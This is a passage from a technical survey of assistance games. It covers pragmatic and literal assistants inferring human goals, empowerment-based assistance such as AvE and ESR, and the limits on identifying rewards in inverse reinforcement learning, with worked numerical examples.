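In practice, no coordinator exists, and a designer can program only the assistant. Laidlaw and colleagues credit Shah and colleagues (2020), in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, with showing that once the designer fixes a human policy π_H, the assistant's best response is the solution to a single-agent POMDP in which θ is the hidden part of the state. This is Fern and colleagues' hidden-goal model, except that the person following the fixed policy may now be teaching the assistant.

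Shah and colleagues compare this with systems that first learn a reward and then act on it. They argue that an assistant gains by using one policy for both learning and acting, because it can weigh what an action will achieve against what the assistant will learn from it. A kitchen task in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) can illustrate this. The person wants either soup or salad. Both need chopped tomatoes and bread that is sliced and then toasted. The soup also needs puréed tomatoes, and the salad needs chopped spinach. A system that had to learn the recipe before starting would delay every step. An assistant that plans over its belief can do the three shared steps immediately while watching the person. It needs to know which dish the person wants only before the last step, and it has no reason to ask a question if the answer would not change what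 it does next.

Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019), in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, found that such behaviour can emerge from training alone. They trained two neural networks together to collect objects on a 5 × 5 grid. Only one, the principal, knew which of two kinds of object to collect, but both received the same reward. When each move by the principal carried a penalty of 0.4, the pair earned an average reward of 3.6, compared with 1.2 for a principal working alone and 4.0 for a pair whose assistant knew the right kind from the start. Where it was useful, the assistants learned to seek information and even ask questions by moving about the grid. People who took the principal's role also scored significantly higher with a trained assistant than alone.

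### Pedagogic people and pragmatic assistants

The assistant still needs to assume some human policy when it plans. Fisac and colleagues took theirs from research on how people teach each other. A pedagogic person chooses actions partly to reveal the goal. A pragmatic assistant interprets the actions with that in mind, much as a listener considers why a speaker chose one word over another. A literal assistant interprets them only as attempts to do the task.

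In their model, people can usually tell what a robot is about to do from the start of its movement, so the person sees the assistant's action a_R before choosing a_H. The choice follows the Boltzmann rule:

π_H(a_H | s, b, a_R; θ) ∝ exp(β Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ))

(∝ means "proportional to".) Unlike the Q in ordinary IRL, this one depends on the assistant's belief b. An action that corrects a mistaken belief has a higher value because the assistant will be more useful afterwards. The assistant uses the same rule to model the person when it updates its belief, so the value of an action depends on how the assistant will interpret it, and the right interpretation depends on which actions the person finds valuable. Working backwards from the end of the task, Fisac and colleagues look for a fixed point at every step, where the person's policy and the assistant's interpretation are consistent with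 each other.

In one run of the kitchen task, the person wants soup, but the assistant initially believes they want salad. On the second turn, the person waits. A pragmatic assistant reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach, so waiting suggests soup, and it gets the meal right. A literal assistant sees the person do the same things but fails to work out the recipe.

Fisac and colleagues then solved a version with four recipes, in which the assistant began with no idea which the person wanted. These are the chances of cooking the right one:

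| How rational the person is | Expert person, literal assistant | Pedagogic person, pragmatic assistant |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

A fairly careless teacher (β = 2.5) paired with a pragmatic assistant does about as well as a faultless expert paired with a literal one. But all the people were simulated, and the pedagogic ones behaved exactly according to the assistant's model of them.

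There can also be more than one fixed point. Suppose a person has a red button and a blue button and wants the assistant to fetch a red or a blue object. Pressing the red button for the red object is the obvious convention, but pressing it for the blue object also works if both sides expect it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume for their best pair of policies that the players agreed on a convention in advance, but admit that this is not feasible with real people. A pair might instead settle on a convention through practice. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study games that the same two players repeat many times, and measure how far the pair falls short of the best joint policies in hindsight.

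### A ceiling on what an onlooker can infer

*One Step to Alignment* (Lazarski, 2026), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, proves that a literal assistant needs more than better evidence from a more rational person whose every move has a purpose. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) works through the argument with a block-building game.

In the game, the person wants one of two shapes, each made of four blocks. The person puts down the first block and the assistant stacks a second on top of it, which is right for both shapes. The wide shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. Direction doesn't matter, so each player has just two sensible moves, side or top. The person places the third block and the assistant places the fourth. Each correct block earns the pair +1 and each wrong one −1.

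The analysis uses four models of the players, and each after the first reasons about the one before it. The first two are the classical view. H0 is a person who acts as if no assistant existed and chooses actions by the Boltzmann rule with rationality β. R1 is an assistant that assumes it is watching H0, updates its belief by Bayes' rule and then chooses its move with a Boltzmann rule.

Suppose that H0 is perfectly rational. With the wide shape in mind, H0 always places the third block at the side. With the tall shape in mind, side and top are equally good, because someone working alone will have to place both blocks anyway, so H0 picks each half the time. If R1's prior belief in the wide shape is b, then after seeing a block at the side its belief is

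b × 1 ÷ (b × 1 + (1 − b) × ½) = 2b ÷ (1 + b)

For a prior of 0.30 this comes to 0.6 ÷ 1.3 = 0.46. R1 still assigns the tall shape a slightly higher probability, so it completes that shape by putting the last block on top. Placing the third block on top instead would not help a person who wants the wide shape. A block on top is wrong for that shape, so R1 would rule out the wide shape and complete the tall one by placing the last block at the side.

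Greater rationality doesn't help, because the calculation already assumes a perfectly rational person. In general, let k be the number of best moves for the true goal θ* and m the number for a rival goal θ′, and suppose that every best move for θ* is also a best move for θ′. After one of these moves, R1's belief in θ* can rise no higher than

m·b(θ*) ÷ (m·b(θ*) + k·b(θ′))

In the block game, k = 1 and m = 2. The ceiling falls below one half whenever the prior is under one third, and R1 then always builds the wrong shape for someone who wants the wide one. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call such an assistant incorrigible, meaning that the person can't correct it. They apply the word only to the short term, and it fits only if the person has no other moves, such as taking a block away or saying no.

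### How the pragmatic reading removes the ceiling

H2 is a pedagogic person who works out how R1 would respond to each possible move and chooses the move that will earn the pair the most. With a prior of 0.30, and with R1's own rationality set at 1, R1 follows a side block with another side block 46% of the time. After a block on top, R1 knows that the goal is the tall shape and makes the mistake of adding another on top only 12% of the time. H2 can therefore expect these rewards:

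| H2's move | If the goal is the wide shape | If the goal is the tall shape |
|---|---|---|
| Side | 0.92 | 1.08 |
| Top | −0.24 | 1.76 |

Someone who wants the wide shape should still place the block at the side, but someone who wants the tall shape is no longer indifferent and should place it on top. For that person, top is better by 0.68 because it makes R1 certain of the goal, while placing the block at the side leaves R1 uncertain.

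R3, the pragmatic assistant, assumes that it is watching H2. If it sees a block placed at the side, it infers that the goal is the wide shape, because someone who wanted the tall shape would have placed the block on top. As H2's rationality increases, the probability R3 assigns to the wide shape approaches 1, as long as its prior was above zero. R3 then places the last block at the side and completes the correct shape.

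H2's preference comes entirely from R1's mistakes. If R1 always took its best action, then at a prior of 0.30 someone who wanted the tall shape would earn 2 with either move and would have no reason to signal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac say so themselves and give R1 some noise for this reason. The lower the prior, the more often R1 finishes the tall shape correctly after a side block as well, and the weaker the preference becomes. The following numbers come from putting three priors into their formulas, again with R1's rationality set at 1:

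| Prior on the wide shape | Highest belief R1 can reach | R3's belief when β = 5 | β at which R3's belief passes one half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.93 | about 1 |
| 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.28 | about 10 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 | about 270 |

With a prior of 0.01, someone who wants the tall shape gains only 0.017 by signalling it. R3 reverses its belief only if it models people as noticing a gain that small and acting on it about 99 times in 100. The ceiling does disappear in the limit of perfect rationality, but an assistant with a realistic model of people would have nearly as much trouble correcting itself as a literal one when it starts out confident and wrong.

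Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's test used calculations like these, with no human participants, over a wide range of priors and levels of rationality. In every calculation, the literal belief levels off at the ceiling while the pragmatic belief keeps rising towards 1. They also show that, for priors below one third, the rationality required of the person grows exponentially as R1 becomes less noisy.

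### When one round of reasoning is enough

The reasoning could continue to an H4 who anticipates R3, and so on. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that it can stop at R3 if the game meets two conditions. First, none of H2's best moves for one goal can also be a best move for another, so that each goal has its own signal. Second, after the signal, the pair must still be able to earn as much reward as if the assistant had known the goal from the beginning.

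The block game meets both conditions. Side signals the wide shape and top signals the tall one, and in either case the pair can earn the full 2 points. H2 and R3 then do as well as two players who both know the goal, and no pair of policies can do better. In such games the QMDP shortcut, which treats the goal as known after the next step, is exact because the person's next move reveals the goal. An algorithm can check the two conditions and find the signals in time proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions available to each player, whereas assistance games in general take too much computation to solve exactly while the assistant is running.

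Many tasks won't meet these conditions. Someone who wants paperclips and staples in nearly equal measure has to give up some reward to signal that preference, which breaks the second condition. The first condition also requires at least as many possible moves as possible goals. Someone typing an eight-digit number can't reveal all of it with the first digit, because there are only ten keys to choose from. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave to later work the cases where one move narrows down the goal without identifying it.

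### People who are not teaching

A pragmatic assistant draws stronger conclusions from the same evidence, and those conclusions are wrong if the person had no signal in mind. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask which mistake is worse, interpreting a teacher literally or interpreting someone who is simply doing the task as a teacher. They prove that the second is never better than the first in any game where both players share one payoff. If U is the payoff, H₀ and H₁ are the literal and the pedagogic person, and R₀ and R₁ are the assistants that best respond to each, then

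U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The first inequality holds because R₁ is the best response to H₁. The next holds because the pedagogic person does at least as well with R₀ as the literal person does, which is all that Milli and Dragan assume about teaching. The last holds because R₀ is the best response to H₀. (Their R₀ and R₁ correspond to Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's R1 and R3.)

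The block game shows how much is at stake. Suppose that everyone is perfectly rational, the prior on the wide shape is 0.30, and this is how often people really want it. The pair's average reward is then:

| | Person who teaches | Person who does not |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic assistant | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Literal assistant | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The literal assistant always builds the tall shape and is right 70% of the time. The pragmatic assistant is always right with people who teach. But people who want the tall shape and aren't teaching place their block at the side half the time, which leads the pragmatic assistant to build the wide shape. At this prior, the pragmatic assistant is the better choice if more than about one person in seven teaches. If the prior probability of wanting the wide shape is 0.10, the literal assistant averages 1.8, while the pragmatic assistant averages 1.1 with people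 who don't teach. At least 78% of people would then have to teach for the pragmatic assistant to be the better choice.

Milli and Dragan also looked at what people actually do, using an earlier experiment in which 60 participants moved around a grid. Reaching the goal earned 10 points. Stepping on a tile of a given colour either was safe or lost participants 2 points, and there were three colours, so there were eight possible reward functions. In half of the experiment, participants were asked only to score well. In the teaching half, they were told that another person would learn from their path and that the learner's points would be added to their own bonus.

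As the theory predicts, the pragmatic robot did significantly worse with people who were not teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. But the literal robot also did slightly better than the pragmatic robot with people who were teaching, though that difference was not statistically significant. The pragmatic robot was supposed to do better with them, and its model of teaching came from cognitive science, with settings chosen to match these participants.

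Part of the explanation is that not everyone told to teach does so. The literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of the people who were only scoring points, but the teaching model was the better fit for just 70.0% of the teachers. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pragmatic robot would still have been ahead at 90%, so real teachers must also depart from the model in other ways.

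A more accurate model of people didn't solve the problem. Milli and Dragan gave the pragmatic robot a blend of the two models, which predicted the participants' moves far better than either alone, and its guesses about the reward did not improve. They prove that a model can predict actions better and yet be worse for inferring goals. In their example, two goals can produce three kinds of action, and the middle kind is compatible with both. The data contain three of these ambiguous actions, one from the first goal and two from the second. The model that predicts the actions better treats an ambiguous action as even odds. The other overstates how often the second goal produces it, and so happens to give the right odds of two to one. Its likelihood for the true goals is 0.148, against 0.125 for the better predictor. (The paper prints one exponent too high in this calculation, which would reverse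 the result.)

Milli and Dragan suggest putting the effort into simple assistants that people find easy to teach instead. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that accuracy is not all that matters, because a pragmatic assistant responds more strongly to what the person does, even if its model of them is wrong, and so gives them more control over the outcome. In the block game, a person who knows how the assistant will interpret each move can get either shape from a pragmatic assistant, while a literal one with a low prior on the wide shape will never build it. But someone who doesn't know the convention is worse off with a pragmatic assistant if they want the tall shape and happen to start at the side, because it will build the wrong shape and a literal assistant would have built the right one.

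How often that happens depends on whether people pick up the convention, and neither paper provides evidence on this. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac had no participants. Milli and Dragan's participants recorded their paths for another person to learn from and never saw what a robot inferred from them, so they could not notice a misunderstanding and signal differently the next time.

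## Helping without inferring the goal

Every assistant described so far relies on a model of how people act. If that model is wrong, the assistant can infer the wrong goal, as the pragmatic assistant did in the block game when people weren't teaching. In the third view, the assistant avoids this kind of mistake because it doesn't try to infer the goal. It only tries to expand what the person can achieve through their own actions, for instance by clearing a path.

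*AvE* (Assistance via Empowerment; Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this view with a robot that operates four doors. The person wants to go through door C. A robot that tries to infer the goal mistakenly picks B, so the person can't get through. A robot that follows the third view opens both B and C. It leaves A shut because the person wouldn't fit through it, and D because it leads to the same place as C. This robot doesn't need to know where the person wants to go, but it still needs to know a good deal about the building and the person's size.

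Inference also fails when the true goal is missing from the assistant's list of candidates, because no evidence can raise the probability of a goal that isn't on the list. The person may not even have a settled goal. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, cite arguments that people's goals change and that nobody can identify them with certainty.

Even a robot that correctly infers a person's goal must still choose how to help. In another of Du and colleagues' examples, heavy objects block a hallway that someone wants to walk down. A robot could carry the person to the far end, or it could move the objects so the person can walk. Moving the objects keeps the person in control, and it is still useful if they change their mind halfway.

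The drawback is that the assistant does less. In the wall-or-tower case, it could bring blocks within reach, which suits both plans, but it would have no reason to prefer one plan when placing a block.

### Influence measured in bits

The third view needs a measure of how much a person's actions can achieve. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, proposed one called empowerment. They wanted a single objective that would work for animals and robots without being redesigned for each task. Money, social status and a large choice of moves in a board game all let someone do more later, and Klyubin and colleagues summed up the principle as "everything else being equal, keep your options open".

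Empowerment builds on mutual information, which is how much one learns about a later state S⁺ by being told the action A:

I(A; S⁺) = H(S⁺) − H(S⁺ | A)

H is entropy, the uncertainty about an outcome, measured in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice among four equally likely outcomes has 2. The first term is the uncertainty about the later state when the action is unknown, and the second is the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. If a hundred actions all have the same result, the two terms are equal and the agent has no influence over the later state.

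Suppose a person on a grid can move north, east, south or west, and each move leads to a different cell. If the person is equally likely to choose each move, their influence over the next state is 2 bits. If obstacles block the cells to the south and west, both of those moves leave the person in place. The three possible outcomes then have probabilities of ¼, ¼ and ½, and the person's influence drops to 1.5 bits. An assistant that clears both obstacles restores the lost 0.5 bits, whichever cell the person wants to reach.

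Strictly, the 1.5 bits are the mutual information for someone who chooses evenly. Klyubin and colleagues define empowerment as the channel capacity, the highest mutual information that any way of choosing actions could produce, so it doesn't depend on how the person usually chooses. With the two obstacles in place, the person could make all three outcomes equally likely by trying the blocked moves less often, so the capacity is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits.

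Neither figure depends on whether the outcomes are good. With a single obstacle to the north, the four moves would still have four different results, one of which is staying put, so the person would still have 2 bits. Over several moves, the obstacle would usually reduce the number of bits, because it also blocks access to cells further away.

Empowerment can also rise for reasons that nobody cares about. Klyubin and colleagues calculated it for an agent on an open grid that can move or stand still. The agent can reach 61 cells in five steps, so its empowerment is log₂ 61, or 5.93 bits. A fixed box nearby reduces this to as little as 5.86 bits. A box that the agent can push raises it to as much as 7.79 bits, because the box's final position counts as part of the outcome even if the agent has no use for it.

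Someone also has to decide which outcomes count as different. In *Empowerment*, a second paper from 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv give the example of turning a page with the left or the right hand. The book ends up the same, but the two movements look and feel different.

### Estimating empowerment from random actions

Du and colleagues add the person's empowerment to whatever other reward the assistant already has, such as a penalty for collisions:

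R = R_original + c × empowerment of the person

The number c sets the weight given to empowerment. Finding a policy for the assistant with reinforcement learning then requires a new estimate of empowerment in every state the assistant visits.

Calculating empowerment exactly is too slow for this. The standard method, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, repeatedly adjusts the probability of each action until the mutual information stops rising. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) describes it as unsuitable for a robot that has to compute empowerment while running. Looking further ahead makes the calculation even slower, because the algorithm has to consider sequences of actions. With four possible moves at each step, there are about a million ten-step sequences.

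AvE replaces the calculation with random rollouts, which are simulated futures with random actions. On a small grid, Du and colleagues run 1,000 rollouts and take the logarithm of the number of different end states. They credit counting end states to Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*. Counting fails when positions are continuous, because no two rollouts end in exactly the same place. There, Du and colleagues use the variance of the end states, a measure of how widely they scatter, from as few as ten rollouts. AvE treats wider scatter as a sign that the person has more influence.

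Both estimates get worse as the number of possible states grows. A thousand rollouts can reach at most a thousand different end states, which limits the count to about 10 bits. In a large world, nearly every rollout ends in a new state, so the estimate stays close to that limit whatever the assistant does. Random actions also rarely achieve anything that takes planning. If a door opens only after a specific sequence of ten moves, with four options for each move, a thousand rollouts have about a 0.1% chance of opening it. The estimate would almost always be the same whether or not the door could be opened.

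Another problem with variance is that it measures distance, not the number of options. Someone who can reach only the two ends of a ten-metre corridor has 1 bit of influence, and if both ends are equally likely, the variance is 25. Someone who can stop at any of eleven marks along the corridor has 3.46 bits but a variance of only 10. Random disturbances also increase variance without giving anyone more control. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their proxy assumes small, uniform noise and needs more computation as the number of actions grows.

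### Counting what the person actually does

Myers, Ellis and colleagues, in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, change both the quantity and the way of estimating it. Their effective empowerment is the mutual information under the person's actual policy, where capacity assumes the most informative policy possible. The difference matters if the person on the grid goes north or east 40% of the time each, and south or west 10% of the time each:

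| Obstacles | Capacity (bits) | Influence under this person's policy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | 1.72 |
| North and east | 1.58 | 0.92 |
| South and west | 1.58 | 1.52 |

Clearing either pair of obstacles increases capacity by the same amount. Under the person's own policy, clearing the north and east gains 0.8 bits and clearing the south and west gains 0.2, so the assistant would start with the north and east routes, which the person uses.

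Habits can also make the measure too narrow. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), a paper on the harm that such assistants can do to bystanders, gives the example of two agents locked in separate rooms, only one of whom has a key. It says that the agent with the key has higher effective empowerment even if it chooses to stay inside. That is true of the agent's capacity, but under the formula that Myers and colleagues use, a key that its owner never tries adds nothing to empowerment.

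Their full definition looks more than one step ahead. The future state s⁺ is the state K steps later, where K is random and short delays are likelier than long ones. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the average delay is about ten steps. Effective empowerment adds up the person's influence over s⁺ at every step, with later steps discounted:

E = expected value of Σ γᵗ I(a_H; s⁺ | s_t)

Here a_H is the person's action at step t. Because the sum includes later steps, the assistant has a reason to choose actions now that give the person more influence later.

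### How ESR learns the measure

Mutual information is an average of log P(s⁺ | s, a_H) ÷ P(s⁺ | s), which compares how likely a future state is after the person's action with how likely it was anyway. In a large environment, estimating either probability directly is hard. ESR, or Empowerment via Successor Representations, estimates only their ratio. It trains neural networks to produce three representations, each a list of numbers:

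- φ(s, a_R, a_H) describes where things are heading, given the state, the assistant's action and the person's action.
- φ′(s, a_R) describes the same thing without the person's action.
- ψ(g) describes a possible future state g.

Multiplying two of these lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives a score for how well they match.

The training resembles a matching exercise. ESR takes N recorded moments, together with a state that followed each one. If xᵢ represents moment i and yᵢ the state that followed it, the networks learn to make this sum as large as possible:

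Σ [ log( exp(xᵢ·yᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(xᵢ·yⱼ) ) + log( exp(xᵢ·yᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(xⱼ·yᵢ) ) ]

The first term rewards identifying the right future for each moment from the N candidates, and the second rewards identifying the right moment for each future. This loss is called contrastive because the networks learn by comparing true pairs with false ones. ESR applies it once with φ as x and once with φ′ as x.

After enough training, φ·ψ(g) equals the logarithm of how much likelier g is than usual, given both actions, and φ′·ψ(g) equals the same thing without the person's action (each up to a constant). Subtracting one from the other cancels how common g is in general. What remains is the ratio that ESR needs, and it becomes the assistant's reward:

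r = (φ − φ′)ᵀ ψ(g) ≈ log [ P(g | s, a_R, a_H) ÷ P(g | s, a_R) ]

On the grid with obstacles to the south and west, a person choosing evenly among the four directions has a ¼ probability of being in the cell to the north after one step. If they go there, the assistant earns log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If they walk into an obstacle, they stay in their current cell, which had a probability of ½, and the assistant earns 1 bit. The average is the 1.5 bits calculated earlier. Once the obstacles are gone, the assistant earns 2 bits for every move, so reinforcement learning favours clearing them.

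The whole procedure is a loop:

1. The person and the assistant act together, and ESR stores what happened.
2. ESR updates the three representations with the contrastive loss.
3. A reinforcement learning algorithm updates the assistant's policy using the reward r.
4. The loop starts again, because a new policy changes which futures follow from the person's actions.

ESR needs no simulator and no list of goals, and similar contrastive methods already work well on images. But it needs access to the person's actions, and it learns by trial and error while working with them, so it could often be unhelpful at first.

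*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the same idea to coding assistants. It trains the assistant to supply the longest continuation whose probability under a language model stays above a threshold. Predictable text involves few decisions, so the assistant writes the boilerplate and leaves the design choices to the programmer.

### A floor under the person's reward

More influence is worth having only if it helps people get what they want. Myers and colleagues prove a theorem that connects the two:

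√E ≤ (β/e) × J, or equivalently J ≥ (e/β) × √E

J is the person's reward, averaged over the goals they might have and over starting states, on a scale from 0 to 1. β is the person's rationality in the Boltzmann model, and e is about 2.718. E is in nats, and 1 bit is about 0.69 nats. If β is 5 and E is 0.5, the person's average reward is at least 0.38.

The theorem assumes a Boltzmann-rational person who takes the assistant's policy into account, and it holds only for γ close enough to 1. It also needs two assumptions about the world:

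- The possible rewards are spread uniformly over states, so that no state is likelier than another to be the one the person values.
- Every state is reachable, given enough time.

The proof concerns a future state so distant that a single action no longer affects it directly. The two are then related only through the person's goal, which influences both. So the action can't reveal more about the future state than it reveals about the goal. A Boltzmann-rational person's actions reveal the goal only to the extent that some are worth more to them than others. Myers and colleagues bound the information an action reveals about the goal by (βJ/e)², which gives the theorem.

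The theorem guarantees only a minimum reward for the person. An assistant that raises E raises that minimum, but a different assistant with a lower E might give the person more reward.

### When people want only a few things

The assumption of uniform rewards is doubtful for most real tasks. Under it, every arrangement of the dust in a room is as likely to be the goal as a clean floor. Myers and colleagues write in an appendix that their argument also works for some other distributions, but that in general it needs a correction term favouring the states people are more likely to want, which they don't derive. An assistant that used such a term would have to know which goals are common, but not which goal this person has.

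Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, show how badly things can go without this knowledge. In their example, a person has one of four goals and three steps to reach it, and a board has seven switches that are irrelevant to all four goals. The assistant can either make the goals reachable and freeze the switches, or free the switches and block all the goals.

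With the switches free, the person can flip one of seven or none at each step, so there are 8³ possible histories and the capacity is 9 bits. With the goals reachable, the person can reach any of four goals at any of three steps, or none, so there are 13 histories and the capacity is 3.7 bits. An assistant that maximises capacity therefore chooses the switches, and the person can't achieve anything they want. More switches or more steps would widen the gap without limit.

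Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also apply this result to ESR, but the example does not show whether it holds there, because ESR measures influence under the person's actual policy. If the person ignores the switches and keeps trying to reach their goal, they have no influence when the goals are blocked and 2 bits when the goals are reachable, so ESR's measure would favour the right choice.

However, it fails for the kind of person the theorem assumes. If every goal is out of reach, all actions are equally worthless, and a Boltzmann-rational person picks among them at random. With eleven actions, four aimed at the goals and seven at the switches, random choices would produce about 8.2 bits of influence over the three steps, while the helpful policy can produce at most 3.7. An assistant that maximised influence under the actual policy would again choose the switches. The theorem excludes this case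 only because it assumes that people want particular switch settings as often as anything else.

Swapping a person's controls also need not change their measured influence. In another example from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, a person has two possible goals and succeeds 90% of the time. If the assistant swaps the controls, so that aiming for one goal produces the other, the mutual information between goals and outcomes remains 0.9 bits but the person never succeeds. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the person knows how the assistant behaves and would aim for the opposite goal, but real people would first have to notice the swap.

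Heitzig and Potham propose a different measure of power. They estimate the probability that the person would attain each goal on a list if they tried, then combine these probabilities into one score. The switches add nothing to this score, and swapped controls reduce it to its minimum until the person adapts. The assistant doesn't need to know which goal the person has, but it needs a list of possible goals and a model of how people pursue them. It can therefore still make some of the mistakes that the third view was meant to avoid.

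### When the horizon is long

The theorem has another weakness, which doesn't depend on what people want. The theorem applies when γ is close to 1, and its proof relies on the far future being the same whatever the person does now. But effective empowerment, the quantity in the guarantee, measures how much the person's present action affects the future, so it shrinks as the horizon grows.

Suppose a person decides at every step whether to spend the next one in the kitchen or the garden. They have complete control over where they will be next. If they choose at random, a present choice affects s⁺ only when s⁺ happens to be the very next state, which has a probability of 1 − γ. Their effective empowerment is then:

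| γ | Influence of one choice (bits) | Discounted total, E (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| 0.9 | 0.0072 | 0.072 |
| 0.99 | 0.00007 | 0.0072 |

The theorem's Boltzmann-rational person chooses almost at random. With J on a scale from 0 to 1, a single step in the preferred room adds at most 1 − γ to the person's return. For γ = 0.99 and β = 5, even someone with the strongest possible preference picks the better room only 51% of the time. The theorem guarantees this population an average reward of about 0.04, but people who chose entirely at random would average 0.5. Raising β would make them choose the better room more often, but it would also lower the guarantee for any given E, because β is in the denominator.

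(The appendix also describes the rewards as averaging zero, which conflicts with a scale from 0 to 1. If they do average zero, the people in this example earn only about 0.004 and the inequality is false.)

A choice with permanent consequences would keep influencing the far future, but in their proof, Myers and colleagues treat the assumption that every state is reachable as ruling out such choices. In their experiments, they normally set γ to 0.9, where a choice still has some measurable influence on what follows. They don't say how close to 1 γ must be for the theorem to hold, so it is unclear whether the guarantee covers the assistants they trained.

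## Whether behaviour can reveal a goal at all

An assistant that avoids inferring a person's goal misses some chances to help, so it matters how well inference could work at its best. Even with unlimited data, when the assistant knows exactly how often the person takes each action in every state, many goals can still fit the person's behaviour.

Some kinds of reward function can fit any policy, so more data can't exclude them. One is the all-zero reward that Ng and Russell encountered, under which any behaviour is optimal. Another gives a reward of 1 for whatever the person was going to do anyway and 0 for everything else.

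Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, describe the usual ways of handling this ambiguity. Some methods choose one reward function by a rule of thumb, as Ng and Russell did. Others add information until only one remains. More recent work keeps the whole feasible set, meaning every reward function under which the observed behaviour is optimal. This preserves the uncertainty, but the set always includes the all-zero reward, under which any behaviour is optimal.

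Allowing fewer reward functions can also backfire. Suppose the only feature is whether a road is a highway, and a driver takes the highway from home but the back road from the office. If both choices are optimal and nothing else differs, the weight on highways must be zero, and the driver appears to have no preferences. Lazzati and colleagues prove for a general class of problems that the feasible set can shrink in this way to the all-zero reward alone.

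### The same wall, scored differently

A second kind of ambiguity is called potential-based shaping. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state, called its potential, and change the reward to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole run, each state's potential is added when the person arrives and subtracted when they leave, and the discounting makes the two cancel. Only the starting state's potential remains, and the person can't change where they started.

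The wall-builder from earlier earns +1 for each correct block, with γ = 0.9. Let Φ be the number of changes still needed to finish the wall. Shaping then turns the +1 per correct block into a fee of 0.1, charged after every step for each change still outstanding:

| First move | Value with +1 per correct block | Value with the fee |
|---|---|---|
| Next block in the row | 2.71 | −0.29 |
| Pause | 2.44 | −0.56 |
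| Block on top | 2.10 | −0.90 |

Every value falls by 3, the potential of the starting state. The differences in value between moves stay the same, so perfectly rational and Boltzmann-rational builders both behave as before. An assistant can't tell which scoring the person has in mind, but it doesn't need to, because both scorings rank every way of building the wall identically, even if the assistant places some of the blocks.

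### One free number for every state

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out the full extent of the ambiguity for a person who makes random slips. Given the observed policy π, the reward functions that fit are exactly those of the form

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

Here λ measures how noisy the person's choices are and corresponds to 1/β, v(s) is the total reward the person expects from state s onwards, and E averages over the possible next states. Any function of the state can serve as v.

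This is because a noisy person of this kind chooses each action with probability exp((Q − v)/λ), so their choices reveal Q − v, which equals λ log π. Q is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what comes next, r + γE[v(s′)]. Solving for r gives the formula, but the behaviour doesn't determine v. For the driver who takes the highway on eight days out of ten, setting λ = 1 and v = 0 everywhere gives the highway a reward of log 0.8 = −0.22 and the back road log 0.2 = −1.61, as if the driver cared about the roads and not about where they lead.

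Cao and colleagues also count the unknowns that behaviour leaves undetermined. With n states and k actions, there are n × k rewards to find. The action frequencies in each state add up to 1, so across all states they provide only n × (k − 1) independent values, which leaves n unknowns, one for each state.

Their proof covers a person who maximises reward plus a bonus for varying their actions, a slightly different model from the Boltzmann-rational person used so far. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that both models leave exactly the same ambiguity about the person's reward.

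If the reward can take any value in any state, behaviour leaves a trillion numbers undetermined for a robot arm with a trillion states, and 10^1,100 for the Minecraft game. Laidlaw and colleagues' reward is always the edit distance to some house, so only the house is unknown, and someone who wants a different house will eventually build differently. High dimension makes the ambiguity worse to the extent that the designer lets the reward vary freely from state to state.

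### A coffee machine that breaks

Whether the ambiguity matters depends on what the assistant will do with the answer. Suppose a person has no coffee and stands in front of a machine. At each step they can press its button, which brings coffee, or wait. Once they have coffee they keep it. With γ = 0.9 and β = 1, two quite different goals predict the same behaviour:

| | Wants coffee | Wants to press the button |
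|---|---|---|
| Reward for each step with coffee | 1 | 0 |
| Reward for each press | 0 | 9 |
| Value of pressing now | 9 | 9 |
| Value of waiting one step first | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| How often they press while they have no coffee | 71% | 71% |

Giving "has coffee" a potential of 10 turns the first column into the second. An imitator can ignore the difference, since it will press the button and get coffee either way.

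Now suppose the machine breaks, so pressing the button does nothing, but an assistant could fetch coffee from another floor. If the person wants coffee, fetching it is worth 9 and leaving them at the machine is worth nothing. If they want to press the button, leaving them there is worth 9 at every step, or 90 in total, and fetching coffee would only interrupt them. An assistant that had concluded the person wants to press the button would leave them at the broken machine, even if they wanted coffee.

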